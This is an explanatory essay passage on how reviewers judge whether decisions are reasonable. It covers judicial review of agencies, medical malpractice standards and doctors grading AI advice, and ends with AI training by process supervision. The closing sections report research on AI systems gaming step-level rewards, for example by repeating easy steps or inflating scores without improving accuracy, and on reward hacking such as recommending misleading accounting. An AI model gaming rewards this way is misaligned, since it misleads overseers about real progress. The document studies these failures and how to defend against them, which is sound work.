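Judges who disagree this much about asylum claims are unlikely to do better with toxicology. The political scientist Martin Shapiro wrote that "Courts cannot take a hard look at materials they cannot understand." He and other critics also say that agency lawyers write much of the record to satisfy the court, whatever the real reasons for the decision. Stephenson accepts all of this for the sake of argument, and shows that a court could still learn something from a thorough explanation because it took a lot of work to produce.

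His argument depends on two assumptions. The agency and the court must want some of the same things, so that a rule the agency values highly is more likely to be one the court would approve. The court must also be able to tell roughly how much effort went into the explanation, even if it can't tell whether the explanation is correct.

Suppose the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is considering a limit on a workplace pollutant. OSHA thinks the limit is worth its cost if it saves at least 12 lives a year. The court would want at least 18. OSHA knows how many lives the limit would save, but the court knows only that the number is between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely.

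1. Before OSHA acts, the court's best estimate is the midpoint, 10 lives.
2. OSHA adopts the limit. It would not have done so for fewer than 12 lives, so the number must lie between 12 and 20. The court's estimate rises to 16, which is still too low.
3. OSHA also submits a long and detailed record. The court can't follow the science, but it can see that the work used up staff and money that OSHA could have spent elsewhere. Suppose OSHA valued those resources as highly as saving four lives.
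4. OSHA would have paid that price only if the limit saved at least 12 + 4 = 16 lives. The number now lies between 16 and 20, the estimate rises to 18, and the court upholds the limit.

In general, let *a* be the number of lives that would satisfy the agency, *j* the number that would satisfy the court, *B* the highest possible number and *x* the cost of the record measured in lives. The court's estimate is then (*a* + *x* + *B*)/2, so the record must cost at least

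*x* = 2*j* − *a* − *B*

which here is 36 − 12 − 20 = 4. If OSHA would settle for 6 lives and the court for 12, the formula gives −2, and OSHA needs no record at all. The mere fact that it chose to regulate raises the court's estimate to 13. Stephenson offers this as one explanation of why judges defer to experts.

When the court demands reasons, OSHA gives up on limits that would save between 12 and 16 lives, because they aren't worth the paperwork. Half of the limits that get through still save fewer than the 18 lives the court wanted, but three-quarters would fall short if the court simply approved everything OSHA chose to adopt.

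Some opinions read as if judges respond to effort. In 1980 a federal appeal court upheld OSHA's exposure limit for lead after praising the agency's "voluminous" and "extremely detailed" evidence. A year later the same court upheld EPA standards for coal-fired power plants in a 110-page opinion, in which the judges said they had looked at the record about as hard as "mortal judges" could. But a judge who had followed the science could have written the same words, and Stephenson doesn't claim that signalling is the only purpose of review, or even the main one. Effort also fails as a signal if the agency cares only about things the court thinks irrelevant. For example, an agency that existed to protect established firms from competitors might put the most effort into its worst rules.

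### When thorough reasons cost almost nothing

Suppose OSHA uses an AI model to write the record, and the cost falls from the equivalent of four lives to a tenth of one. A limit that saves 13 lives is now worth defending, and its record looks as thorough as one for a limit that saves 20. Until the court notices the change, it keeps approving any limit with a thick record, and the share of approved limits that fall short of its standard rises from half to about three-quarters. Once the court notices, its estimate of the lives a limit saves drops back to just over 16. It then has to reject every limit, including the best ones, because it can no longer tell those from the rest.

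Stephenson foresaw a mild version of this. He predicted that agencies with many skilled lawyers would have to produce better records than other agencies to persuade a court of the same thing. An agency that got better at writing records would benefit only until judges noticed and demanded more. Raising demands works with human lawyers because longer records cost more to produce. With AI, a court might have to demand a record forty times as long before the cost became a burden, and no judge could read a record of that length.

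An AI system that makes the decision itself breaks the link more completely. When OSHA's staff spend a year on one rule, they give up other rules they care about. The system that chose Mill Bridge gave up nothing to write its page of reasons, and it could have written an equally careful page for Park. The city therefore can't judge how strong the case for Mill is from the length and polish of the page.

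A record's content can still be informative. Stephenson assumed that judges learn nothing from it only to isolate the effect of the effort spent producing the record, and he calls that assumption an exaggeration. But reviewers who used to rely partly on visible effort now have to rely on checking the content, which takes expertise.

### Does demanding reasons slow government down?

Critics of close review have long complained about the effort it demands, which is what makes Stephenson's signal work. They say close review causes "ossification", in which agencies make rules more slowly, or give up on them, because the rules take so much work to defend in court. The law professor Thomas McGarity wrote that assembling the record and drafting the explanation may be the most time-consuming part of making a rule. Caputo notes that the explanation for the air-quality standard that took three years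 to change ran to 200 pages, although the statute requires a "concise general statement".

The best-known example is a 1992 ruling on OSHA's attempt to set limits for 428 workplace air contaminants at once. A federal appeal court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had not explained the risk from each substance. The judges acknowledged that the agency lacked the resources to analyse all 428 in detail, but held that the statute required it to do so. McGarity thought OSHA had acted reasonably and that judges with no experience of such work had imposed pointless demands.

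Scholars disagree about a similar case from 1991, in which another appeals court overturned the EPA's ban on asbestos products. McGarity thought the judges "almost certainly got it wrong". Sunstein also found errors in their analysis, but approved of their approach because it stopped the EPA from relying on unjustified assumptions.

There is also evidence against ossification. Studies by the law professor William Jordan and by Patricia Wald, the judge who wrote the power-plant opinion, found that courts rarely sent back important rules in a way that seriously hindered an agency's main goals. Jordan conceded that such studies cannot measure the delay and extra paperwork that review imposes. They also miss rules that agencies never attempted, because they look only at rules that reached a court. Courts are not the only cause of delay, however. Shapiro and Murphy, in *Arbitrariness Review Made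 Reasonable*, describe how judges, with help from Congress and presidents, added to the procedure for making rules over fifty years.

Stephenson suggests that judges who can't measure a rule's benefits may want weak rules to be too expensive to defend, so the "ossification" critics complain about may just be this filter working. His model supports this only in part, because in the example OSHA also has to spend the equivalent of four lives on every good limit. AI could remove that expense and let agencies act faster, but it would also remove the court's filter.

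### When the agency itself uses AI

Courts will soon have to review decisions made with AI, if they aren't already. According to Caputo, US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude of Democracy Forward, a legal organisation, propose that judges look harder at an AI-assisted decision when Congress left the agency many value judgments to make, when the AI did substantive work such as drafting the rule, or when people's rights or safety are at stake. They offer these factors as a starting point.

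Orbea and Froude's argument rests partly on the claim that AI models cannot weigh evidence and give reasons for a choice, which becomes harder to maintain as models improve. Stephenson's model gives a better reason for closer scrutiny, because reasons that are easy to produce no longer signal effort, however well the AI reasons. Orbea and Froude are also fairly relaxed about experts using AI to summarise documents, provided that officials make sure nothing relevant is missing. That may be difficult. If a summary of the bridge files left out the ambulance route, an official who relied on it might never know to consider the route.

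Caputo would have courts examine an agency's AI tools as well as its reasons. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, versions and test results, and judges would defer to an agency that had audited its systems to a set standard. One audit could serve for many decisions, keeping costs down. The audit could show a court that a tool is usually reliable, but it would not replace the signal in Stephenson's model, from which the court could infer how much the agency valued the particular rule under review.

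## How does medicine decide whether a doctor's choice was acceptable?

When a patient sues a doctor for negligence, other doctors testify about whether the treatment was acceptable, whereas judges reviewing a government agency mostly work from its file. The court compares the doctor with a "standard of care", the level of skill and care that the law expects from the profession. Judges who know little medicine can therefore look for the limits of what is defensible by asking which choices competent colleagues would defend. But those colleagues may disagree, and sometimes they all share the same bad habit.

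### A responsible body of opinion

MDDUS, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, recounts John Bolam's case in *A responsible body of medical men* (2021). Bolam had suffered from depression for more than a decade when he admitted himself to a London psychiatric hospital in 1954. His doctors used electroconvulsive therapy, which causes a seizure with an electric current. They gave him no muscle relaxant and did not restrain his limbs, and the seizure fractured his pelvis. Some doctors would have taken these precautions, but many believed that restraints could make a fracture more likely.

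At the *Bolam* trial in 1957, Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if "a responsible body of medical men" in the same field would regard what he did as proper practice, even if other doctors take the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital, and English courts have applied the *Bolam* test ever since.

A doctor can meet the test by doing what a responsible minority of doctors would do, even if most would do something else. The test also guards against outcome bias. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, considered an operation that had turned out to be unnecessary. Lord Scarman held that this did not prove negligence if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the decision to operate when it was made. He also held that a judge could not find negligence just by preferring one respectable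 body of opinion to another.

*Bolam* is still the law. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who might have had inflammation around his heart. He was not in pain when she saw him, and the diagnosis was unclear. He died four days later. One expert said doctors usually prescribed the drugs even without pain, to reduce the fluid around the heart. Another saw no benefit without pain and said the man's stomach trouble was a reason to avoid them. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable, so the family lost.

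The family had argued that the doctor should at least have told him about the drugs. The UK Supreme Court answered with the example of a doctor who can think of ten possible treatments and judges four of them reasonable. She need not mention the other six if a responsible body of opinion supports ruling them out. She must explain all four reasonable treatments so that the patient can choose among them. The *Bolam* test does not determine which of their risks she must disclose, because patients have a right to decide what risks to run.

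### When the experts' reasons don't hold up

Under a test that relies on colleagues, a doctor can defend almost any choice if enough of them will testify. The House of Lords faced this problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). *The Bolam Test Lives On* (Fordham, 1998) describes and criticises the decision.

Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Twice in one afternoon he turned white and struggled for breath, then recovered. A nurse called the senior doctor both times, but neither the doctor nor a deputy came. During a third episode his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage and later died. The health authority admitted that someone should have come. But only a tube placed in his airway before his heart stopped would have saved him, and the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had been there. The court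 therefore had to decide whether not inserting the tube would have been negligent.

Five experts said that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube after the second episode. Three said that the patient's symptoms did not call for it. The trial judge saw merit in the family's argument that the tube was the safe option, but he thought that relying on it would mean substituting his own view for the experts', so he found for the hospital.

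The House of Lords upheld his decision and added a limit to *Bolam*. A court may reject an expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", although Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected this to happen very seldom. The hospital's expert evidence met this standard because inserting the tube would have meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child who had recovered from both earlier episodes.

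The experts in an earlier case, *Hucks v Cole*, had no such reason. A doctor did not give penicillin to a patient with infected patches of skin, although he knew the bacteria could cause blood poisoning. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same. The Court of Appeal still found him negligent, because the danger was grave, the precaution was easy and inexpensive, and the reasons for omitting it did not stand up to analysis. A judge without medical training can notice that a good reason is missing, just as the justices in the seatbelt case did not need to be engineers to notice that the agency had never discussed airbags.

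Fordham thinks the limit in *Bolitho* is too weak to help patients. In most trials, a judge decides which witness is more convincing. To apply the *Bolitho* limit, the judge has to condemn eminent doctors for holding an opinion that no logic can support, which few judges will do. Five experts supported the family in *Bolitho* and three supported the doctor, so a court looking for the best answer might well have found for the family. Under the *Bolam* test, some patients lose cases they would have won in such a court, so that doctors are not punished for choices that respectable colleagues would have made.

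### A whole profession in the wrong

Barbara Helling began seeing two eye specialists in 1959 because she was short-sighted. In 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys the optic nerve. She had already lost her peripheral vision. When she sued, experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease.

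*Bolam* would have protected the two specialists, and they won in the lower courts. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held them negligent because the glaucoma test was simple, inexpensive and harmless, and could have prevented permanent damage. The majority quoted Judge Learned Hand's earlier opinion that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts must in the end decide what is required.

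Three justices agreed that Helling should be compensated but were uneasy about blaming her doctors. Justice Utter found it illogical for judges without medical training to say that specialists who took all the usual precautions had acted unreasonably. He thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even when they have done nothing wrong.

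The majority used much the same reasoning as *Hucks v Cole*, but they started from the one patient who had gone blind. Eye specialists have to decide whom to test when only about one young patient in 25,000 is ill. If the pressure test wrongly flagged one healthy patient in a hundred, about 250 people would need further tests for every case it found. The court did not consider how often these false positives would occur. Routine testing may still have been worthwhile, but judges who overrule an entire profession have to work that out themselves, which brings them close to correctness review.

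### Custom or reasons?

For most of the twentieth century, American lawyers thought that doctors set their own standard of care by their customary practice. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives two traditional reasons for this privilege: jurors without medical training should not condemn methods that skilled doctors widely use, and people trusted doctors to put patients before profit. Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a decision saying that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

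Peters argues that custom is a poor guide to good medicine. Cancer surgeons were so sure of the radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation, that they held up trials of it for decades. The operation turned out to be worthless. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict blood-sugar control, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of yearly tests. Financial interests can also influence custom, since doctors who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order far more tests from it. And witnesses often don't know how many of their colleagues do what the defendant did, so they testify about good medicine whatever the official rule is.

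In May 2024, the American Law Institute approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. The institute is a private body whose "restatements" of the law guide judges without binding them. The new restatement defines the standard as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Custom is still evidence of competence, but a jury can now find that a common practice falls short. The drafters first wanted to presume that customary care was acceptable, but dropped the idea after lawyers for patients objected. They also avoided asking what a "reasonable" doctor would do. Peters suspects this was because jurors might then invent their own medical standards.

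The change is smaller than it looks. Peters found that by 2000 about 40% of states already used the language of reasonable care. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. The new wording probably would not have helped Barbara Helling, because other eye specialists regarded her doctors' practice as competent. Aaron, a doctor and lawyer, says in Medical Economics' *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025) that it would be very hard to hold a doctor liable for something everyone does, but that liability becomes more likely once a group of doctors regards the practice as unreasonable.

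The choice between a custom test and a test of reasons matters most when a doctor makes a good decision that few others would make. Suppose two strong new trials favour drug B, and a doctor prescribes it while 95% of her colleagues still use drug A. A strict custom test counts this against her, even if B is better. *Bolam* protects her if the other 5% are a responsible body, but not if she is the first to switch. A test of reasons protects her if she can explain the trials and why they apply to her patient. Peters has heard university doctors complain that it was legally safer to do what most doctors did, even when the methods were discredited.

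The one advantage custom has over reasons is that it is hard to fake. A doctor can write a good argument for a mistaken theory, but cannot fake years of use by hundreds of colleagues. This matters for AI systems because they can produce arguments easily. But an AI system trained on doctors' past records will tend to reproduce their customs, including obsolete ones, so its agreement with custom is weak evidence that it chose well.

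### Rating treatments from 1 to 9

Courts usually ask these questions about one patient, after something has gone wrong. In the 1980s the research organisation RAND and the University of California at Los Angeles developed a way to ask them in advance and for many kinds of patient at once. Under the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, for which Fitch and colleagues (2001) wrote *The Rand/UCLA appropriateness method user's manual*, a treatment is appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. The method has four steps:

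1. Researchers review the evidence and write a list of scenarios, each describing a type of patient and a possible treatment.
2. A panel of experts, often nine, rate every scenario from 1 (highly inappropriate) to 9 (highly appropriate), each working alone.
3. The panellists meet, see how their ratings compare with the others', discuss the differences and rate everything again. Nobody has to agree.
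4. The researchers take the median, which is the middle rating, and check how far the ratings spread.

A median of 7 to 9 makes a treatment appropriate and a median of 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate, unless the panel disagrees. On a panel of nine, disagreement means that at least three people rated the treatment between 1 and 3 and at least three rated it between 7 and 9. The treatment then counts as uncertain whatever its median, as in this invented example:

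| | Nine ratings, in order | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
| Treatment B | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain, with disagreement |

The median alone would not show the difference between these two treatments. A court applying *Bolam* might protect both a doctor who gave treatment B and one who withheld it, because each could call several experts in support. A choice rated "uncertain" can therefore be well within the defensible range.

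Discussion appears to make panelists' ratings more logically consistent. *The consistency of panelists' appropriateness ratings*, a study of panels on rectal cancer, looked for pairs of ratings that contradicted each other. For treatment before surgery, 5.62% of ratings were inconsistent in the first round and 2.25% in the second, after the panelists had met. The second-round inconsistencies disappeared when the two scenarios being compared were on the same page of the rating manual, so some of the contradictions came from the manual's layout.

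Who sits on the panel also affects the result. Peters cites research showing that cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them much more often than cardiologists who don't. A panel of only the first group could agree almost perfectly and still get the range wrong.

### How often do reviewers agree?

Hospitals and researchers also ask doctors to read a patient's records and judge the care directly, without a list of rated scenarios. Peters reports that doctors who review the same malpractice cases typically disagree about 25% to 30% of the time. The implied agreement rate of 70% to 75% overstates how much their judgments have in common, because two reviewers will often agree by chance. If each approved 90% of cases at random, they would both approve 81% and both reject 1%, and so agree on 82%.

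Statisticians correct for luck with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

If these two reviewers agreed on 85% of cases, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care* (1992), Goldman reviewed earlier studies of doctors judging one another's work and concluded that the doctors agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

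Hayward and Hofer reached a similar result in 2001 in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*. Fourteen specialists in internal medicine made 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals, judging whether better care could have prevented each one. They rated about 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But when one reviewer rated a death as probably or definitely preventable, the next reviewer agreed only 16% of the time and rated it as definitely not preventable 18% of the time. Reviewers might agree more about whether care was defensible, which is an easier question than whether better care would have saved someone, but Goldman's result suggests that they might not agree much more.

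Jurors, who are not experts, seem to handle this uncertainty by giving doctors the benefit of the doubt. Peters reports that patients win about half of the trials that independent medical reviewers think they should win, and 10% to 20% of those that the reviewers think they should lose. If the reviewers are right and we take 15% as the middle of that range, juries have a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 and a threshold (c) of about 0.5. That makes them worse than the overseer in the earlier bridge example at telling good decisions from bad, and less inclined to reject a decision. But the reviewers are unreliable too, so the jurors may be right in some of the cases where they disagree with the reviewers.

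### Hiding the outcome and adding reviewers

Outcome bias accounts for some of the error in such reviews. Caplan, Posner and Cheney measured it in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care, without telling them the study's purpose or showing anyone both versions of a case.

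The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the harm changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases. These reviewers were practising specialists judging work in their own field, so expertise did not stop the severity of the harm from influencing their judgments.

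Hiding the outcome from reviewers removes this bias. That is difficult in a malpractice case, because the patient's injury is the reason for the case. It is easier with an AI system's decisions, which an overseer can often review before anyone knows the result. Reviewers may also favour or distrust a decision because of who made it, so a fair comparison of doctors and AI should hide that too. Removing names may not be enough if the AI's recommendations have a recognisable style.

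Extra reviewers help with a different problem, random variation between reviewers. The overseer in the bridge example rejected 80% of unreasonable decisions and 10% of reasonable ones. If three such overseers judge independently and the majority decides, they reject about 90% of unreasonable decisions and 3% of reasonable ones. If any one of the three can veto a decision, they reject over 99% of unreasonable decisions but also 27% of reasonable ones.

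These figures are based on the assumption that reviewers make their mistakes independently, which doctors with the same training often do not. Three anaesthetists who know that the patient suffered permanent harm will all tend to judge too harshly, and a majority vote won't correct that. Letting them talk before they vote can bring out facts that one of them missed, but it also makes their votes less independent. The appropriateness method deals with this by collecting the first ratings before the meeting.

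### Doctors grade AI advice

Researchers have used these methods to judge AI systems. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 online visits to an urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, with the technology company K Health. K Health's AI system questioned each patient by chat, read their medical record, and suggested a diagnosis and treatment. A doctor then saw the patient by video and made the decision. The doctor could scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, but nobody knows how often doctors did so.

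Four experienced doctors graded the recommendations, with at least two of them judging each case. They used four grades:

- *optimal*, which meant an appropriate diagnosis and treatment that followed the guidelines;
- *reasonable*, such as treating a sore throat that was probably viral, contrary to the guidelines;
- *inadequate*, such as prescribing antibiotics for a viral illness;
- *potentially harmful*, such as not sending an apparently urgent case to the emergency department.

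The graders rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal and 2.8% potentially harmful. For the doctors' decisions, the figures were 67.1% and 4.6%. The AI and the doctor received equal grades in about two-thirds of visits. For a reasonableness review, the important distinction is between *reasonable* and *inadequate*. The ten-point gap in optimal grades is mainly evidence that the AI followed guidelines more closely.

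The graders often disagreed about whether a recommendation was acceptable. They called in a third colleague whenever the first two differed by more than one grade, for example when one said *optimal* and the other *inadequate*. A difference that large always means one doctor found the recommendation acceptable and the other did not. This happened in 114 (57%) of the 199 visits where the AI and the treating doctor had made different recommendations, but in only 2 of the 85 graded visits where they had agreed. Zeltzer and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.756 between graders, but they calculated it from the final scores, after the graders had discussed their largest disagreements.

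The graders also knew which recommendations came from the AI. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that this could have favoured the AI, since K Health paid for the study, helped run the grading and employed eight of the authors. The study had also left out 133 visits in which the AI was too unsure to give full recommendations. But the comparison was unfair to the AI in another respect, because the graders read the transcript of the video visit, which took place after the AI had made its suggestions. If a patient mentioned a new symptom to the doctor, the AI's advice could look worse because it didn't have that information.

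Later research shows how much AI advice depends on what the patient reports. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a language model gave accurate advice on how urgently to seek care when it worked alone, but was much less accurate when real people described the symptoms. Some users left out important details or misread the answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single word. Ramaswamy and colleagues have since tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on written cases ranging from minor complaints to serious ones. Written cases are easier to grade, but they don't test how well the service gets the facts from a patient.

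Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a larger test from 100 real requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, and had three doctors rate each on a version of the RAND/UCLA scale. The ratings for actions judged appropriate or inappropriate fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. This is much closer agreement than in the urgent care study, but the figure counts small differences as agreement and leaves out the actions judged uncertain, where doctors are most likely to differ. Rating one action at a time is probably also easier than grading a whole treatment plan.

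The best of the 31 AI models made about 12 to 15 severely harmful errors across the 100 cases, and the worst made about 40. Recommending only reassurance in every case would have produced 29. On a subset of the cases, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten internal medicine specialists, who could search the internet but not use AI. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

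More than three-quarters of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a critical test. A doctor who checked each of the AI's recommendations could find them all sensible and still miss most of the severe errors. To notice a missing test, the doctor would have to think of it unprompted, which takes much of the knowledge needed to treat the patient.

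## How is an AI system trained on its process instead of its outcomes?

A doctor who checks an AI system's recommendations is reviewing a finished system, but developers can apply the same kind of judgment during training. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI, a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. Developers can reward the final result, such as a right answer or a profit, which is called outcome supervision, or the steps that led to it, which is called process supervision.

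In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, argued for supervising process. They pointed out that people often trust something before seeing any results. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

### An adviser that learns from foresight

Ought's example is an AI system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Developers could train it on the company's returns, so that it learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to recommend what a human supervisor thinks is good before the results are known, and give the supervisor AI tools for examining each option thoroughly. In a compromise between the two, the supervisor picks several options that look about equally good, and a separate model chooses among them by predicting their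 long-term results.

Training an AI on its supervisor's foresight amounts to reasonableness review repeated many times. Under the compromise, the supervisor approves some of the defensible options, and the predictor chooses among them based on the results it expects. The company gets some use from the predictor without trusting it completely, because the predictor can never pick an option the supervisor has refused. But it could still favour one that the supervisor approved by mistake.

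One reason Ought gives to prefer foresight is that long-range decisions may offer no results to learn from. Developers can find out within minutes whether a video kept someone watching, but a forecast about the next thirty years takes thirty years to check. Systems trained only on results would probably become good at holding people's attention long before they became good at public policy.

The second reason is that a system can game a measure of results. An adviser rewarded for reported profits could learn to recommend better decisions, but could also learn to recommend misleading accounting. Ought expects this problem to grow as systems become more capable, because the measured result is only a stand-in for what the developers want.

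Supervising process requires breaking a long task into short pieces that make sense by themselves, which can be difficult. Ought divides a review of research on iron supplements into steps: clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with weak methods or unsuitable patients, and combine the rest. Deciding whether to launch a product is harder to divide this way. Ought also concedes that developers can nearly always raise a system's score on any one measure by training the whole system on it. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced ones that people had carefully structured. A company's adviser trained on foresight may therefore earn less, at least on paper, than a competitor's adviser trained on outcomes.

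### Marking each step right or wrong

Researchers use "process supervision" for two practices. In the more common one, people or programs mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. This still checks correctness, but one step at a time, so the marker needs to know what a correct step looks like.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using school mathematics. Annotators saw each AI-written solution beside a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Supervising steps barely improved the final answers. A model trained on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate worked human solutions got 22.3%. When a second model helped choose among 96 attempts, the error rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%.

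The models differed more in their reasoning. When the final answer was right, the best model trained directly on final answers alone had still made a mistake in its working 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on feedback about its steps. The annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as a mistake, even though the problems were school mathematics. The model trained on steps had the lower rate whether both annotators had to see the mistake (0.5% against 2.1%) or one was enough (7.1% against 22.8%).

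Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, applied the idea to competition-level problems. Their annotators labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a step-level reward model, a second AI model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, so a single doubtful step can lower the score sharply. A ten-step solution scores about 0.60 if every step has a probability of 0.95, but only about 0.27 if nine steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.30.

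For each of 500 test problems, the reward model trained on step labels picked one solution from a large set, and its pick was right 78.2% of the time. On newer science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but a smaller experiment with identical data also favoured step labels. Both studies are dated because their models were far weaker than today's, but researchers still build on this way of scoring steps.

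The other practice is to judge whether a step looked sensible before anyone knew its result. Suppose the AI system choosing a bridge asks the district engineer whether the crack in Ferry's girder has grown, and the engineer doesn't know. The question produced no information, but a competent person would have asked it. Only this practice is reasonableness review. Lightman and colleagues came close to it, because a positive label meant "correct and reasonable" and annotators could mark a valid but unhelpful step as neutral. But their problems had known answers, so they could always check whether a line of reasoning had worked.

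### A score for steps can also be gamed

Experiments from 2026 suggest that AI systems can game step scores, just as they can game other measures. Ought had hoped that supervising process would prevent such gaming.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small language model on school mathematics under different rewards. The model got 63.7% of answers right when rewarded for steps that matched a reference calculation, compared with 53.8% when rewarded only for the final answer. But in a sample of 45 problems, 10 of the step-trained model's solutions were logically sound throughout, compared with 18 of the answer-trained model's. The step-trained model also wrote the longest solutions, even though the researchers penalised excess length. Its reward was the share of steps that matched, so it could raise the reward by repeating easy steps. A reward weighted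 90% on steps and 10% on the final answer led to 27 sound solutions and 61.1% correct answers.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found more direct evidence in *VeriGate*. When they trained models to maximise the scores of a step-level reward model, the scores rose but the share of right answers stayed flat. The scores matched correctness fairly well on easier problems but much less well on harder ones, where many right solutions scored low. They therefore propose basing rewards on the final answer when some of the model's attempts at a problem are right and others wrong, and using step scores only when every attempt fails. In that case, the model can't learn from final-answer rewards because every attempt receives the same one. The change raised average accuracy by about 20% for the smaller of two models and 12% for the larger.

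Agrawal and colleagues could see that the model was gaming the step scores because a program checked its final answers. Developers of an AI business adviser might have no such check, so rising step scores would look like progress to them.

### Steps that are hard to judge

Steps are easy to check in mathematics because a line of working is usually either valid or invalid on its own. It is harder to check the steps of an AI agent, which acts by using tools such as search engines and company databases.

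*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of agents at work, in which people labelled all 8,509 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. The neutral label covers reasonable steps that achieved little, such as opening a valid web address and finding the page missing. The researchers did not want to count exploration as an error, because an agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to explore. This brings their labels closer to reasonableness review than the mathematical labels are. However, the annotators could see the whole record and the official solution, so hindsight may have influenced them.

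Two annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They agreed much more closely than doctors did in the studies of doctors judging one another's work, but the annotators could consult labels suggested by three AI models.

Fan and colleagues then asked 20 AI models to label the steps. The best, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but it located the first error, or recognised that there was none, in only 65.8% of the records. The first error often matters most to an overseer because later mistakes may follow from it, and an agent may be unable to undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

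The strongest models leaned towards approving steps, unlike most of the models that reviewed restaurant recommendations, and had the most trouble with neutral steps. The value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, when the agent uses what it found or doesn't. Judging steps still helped five models choose the best of eight attempts at hard research questions. All five chose better when they judged the steps as well as the likely result, and one improved from 56.6% to 64.2%.

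A later experiment led by the same researcher suggests why agents are harder to check. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check steps without step labels. The model read a solution, wrote out its thoughts, judged each step and predicted whether the final result was right. Only the prediction was rewarded, but careful checking makes the prediction easier, so the model learned to check. In mathematics, its score for finding the first error rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. On the agent records, its accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ.

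Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to how tightly the steps determine the result. If every step of a mathematical solution is valid, the answer is almost certainly right, but an agent can take only sensible steps and still fail because it left out a necessary one or stopped with too little evidence. Missing tests cause the same problem in medical advice. Fan and colleagues also prove that a model trained to predict results is guaranteed to learn less about the steps when knowing which steps are valid leaves more doubt about the result.

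*FindTheFlaws* (2025) raises the question of whether models trained to check mathematical steps can also find errors in medicine, law or biology. The results with agents are a reason not to assume these models can.

### Approval in place of future rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method that uses an overseer's foresight to train an agent. The training is short-sighted because it optimizes one step at a time, but the overseer who approves each step considers its long-term effects.

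The method defends against reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. It addresses hacks that take several steps, where an early step sets up a later one and neither would earn the full reward alone.

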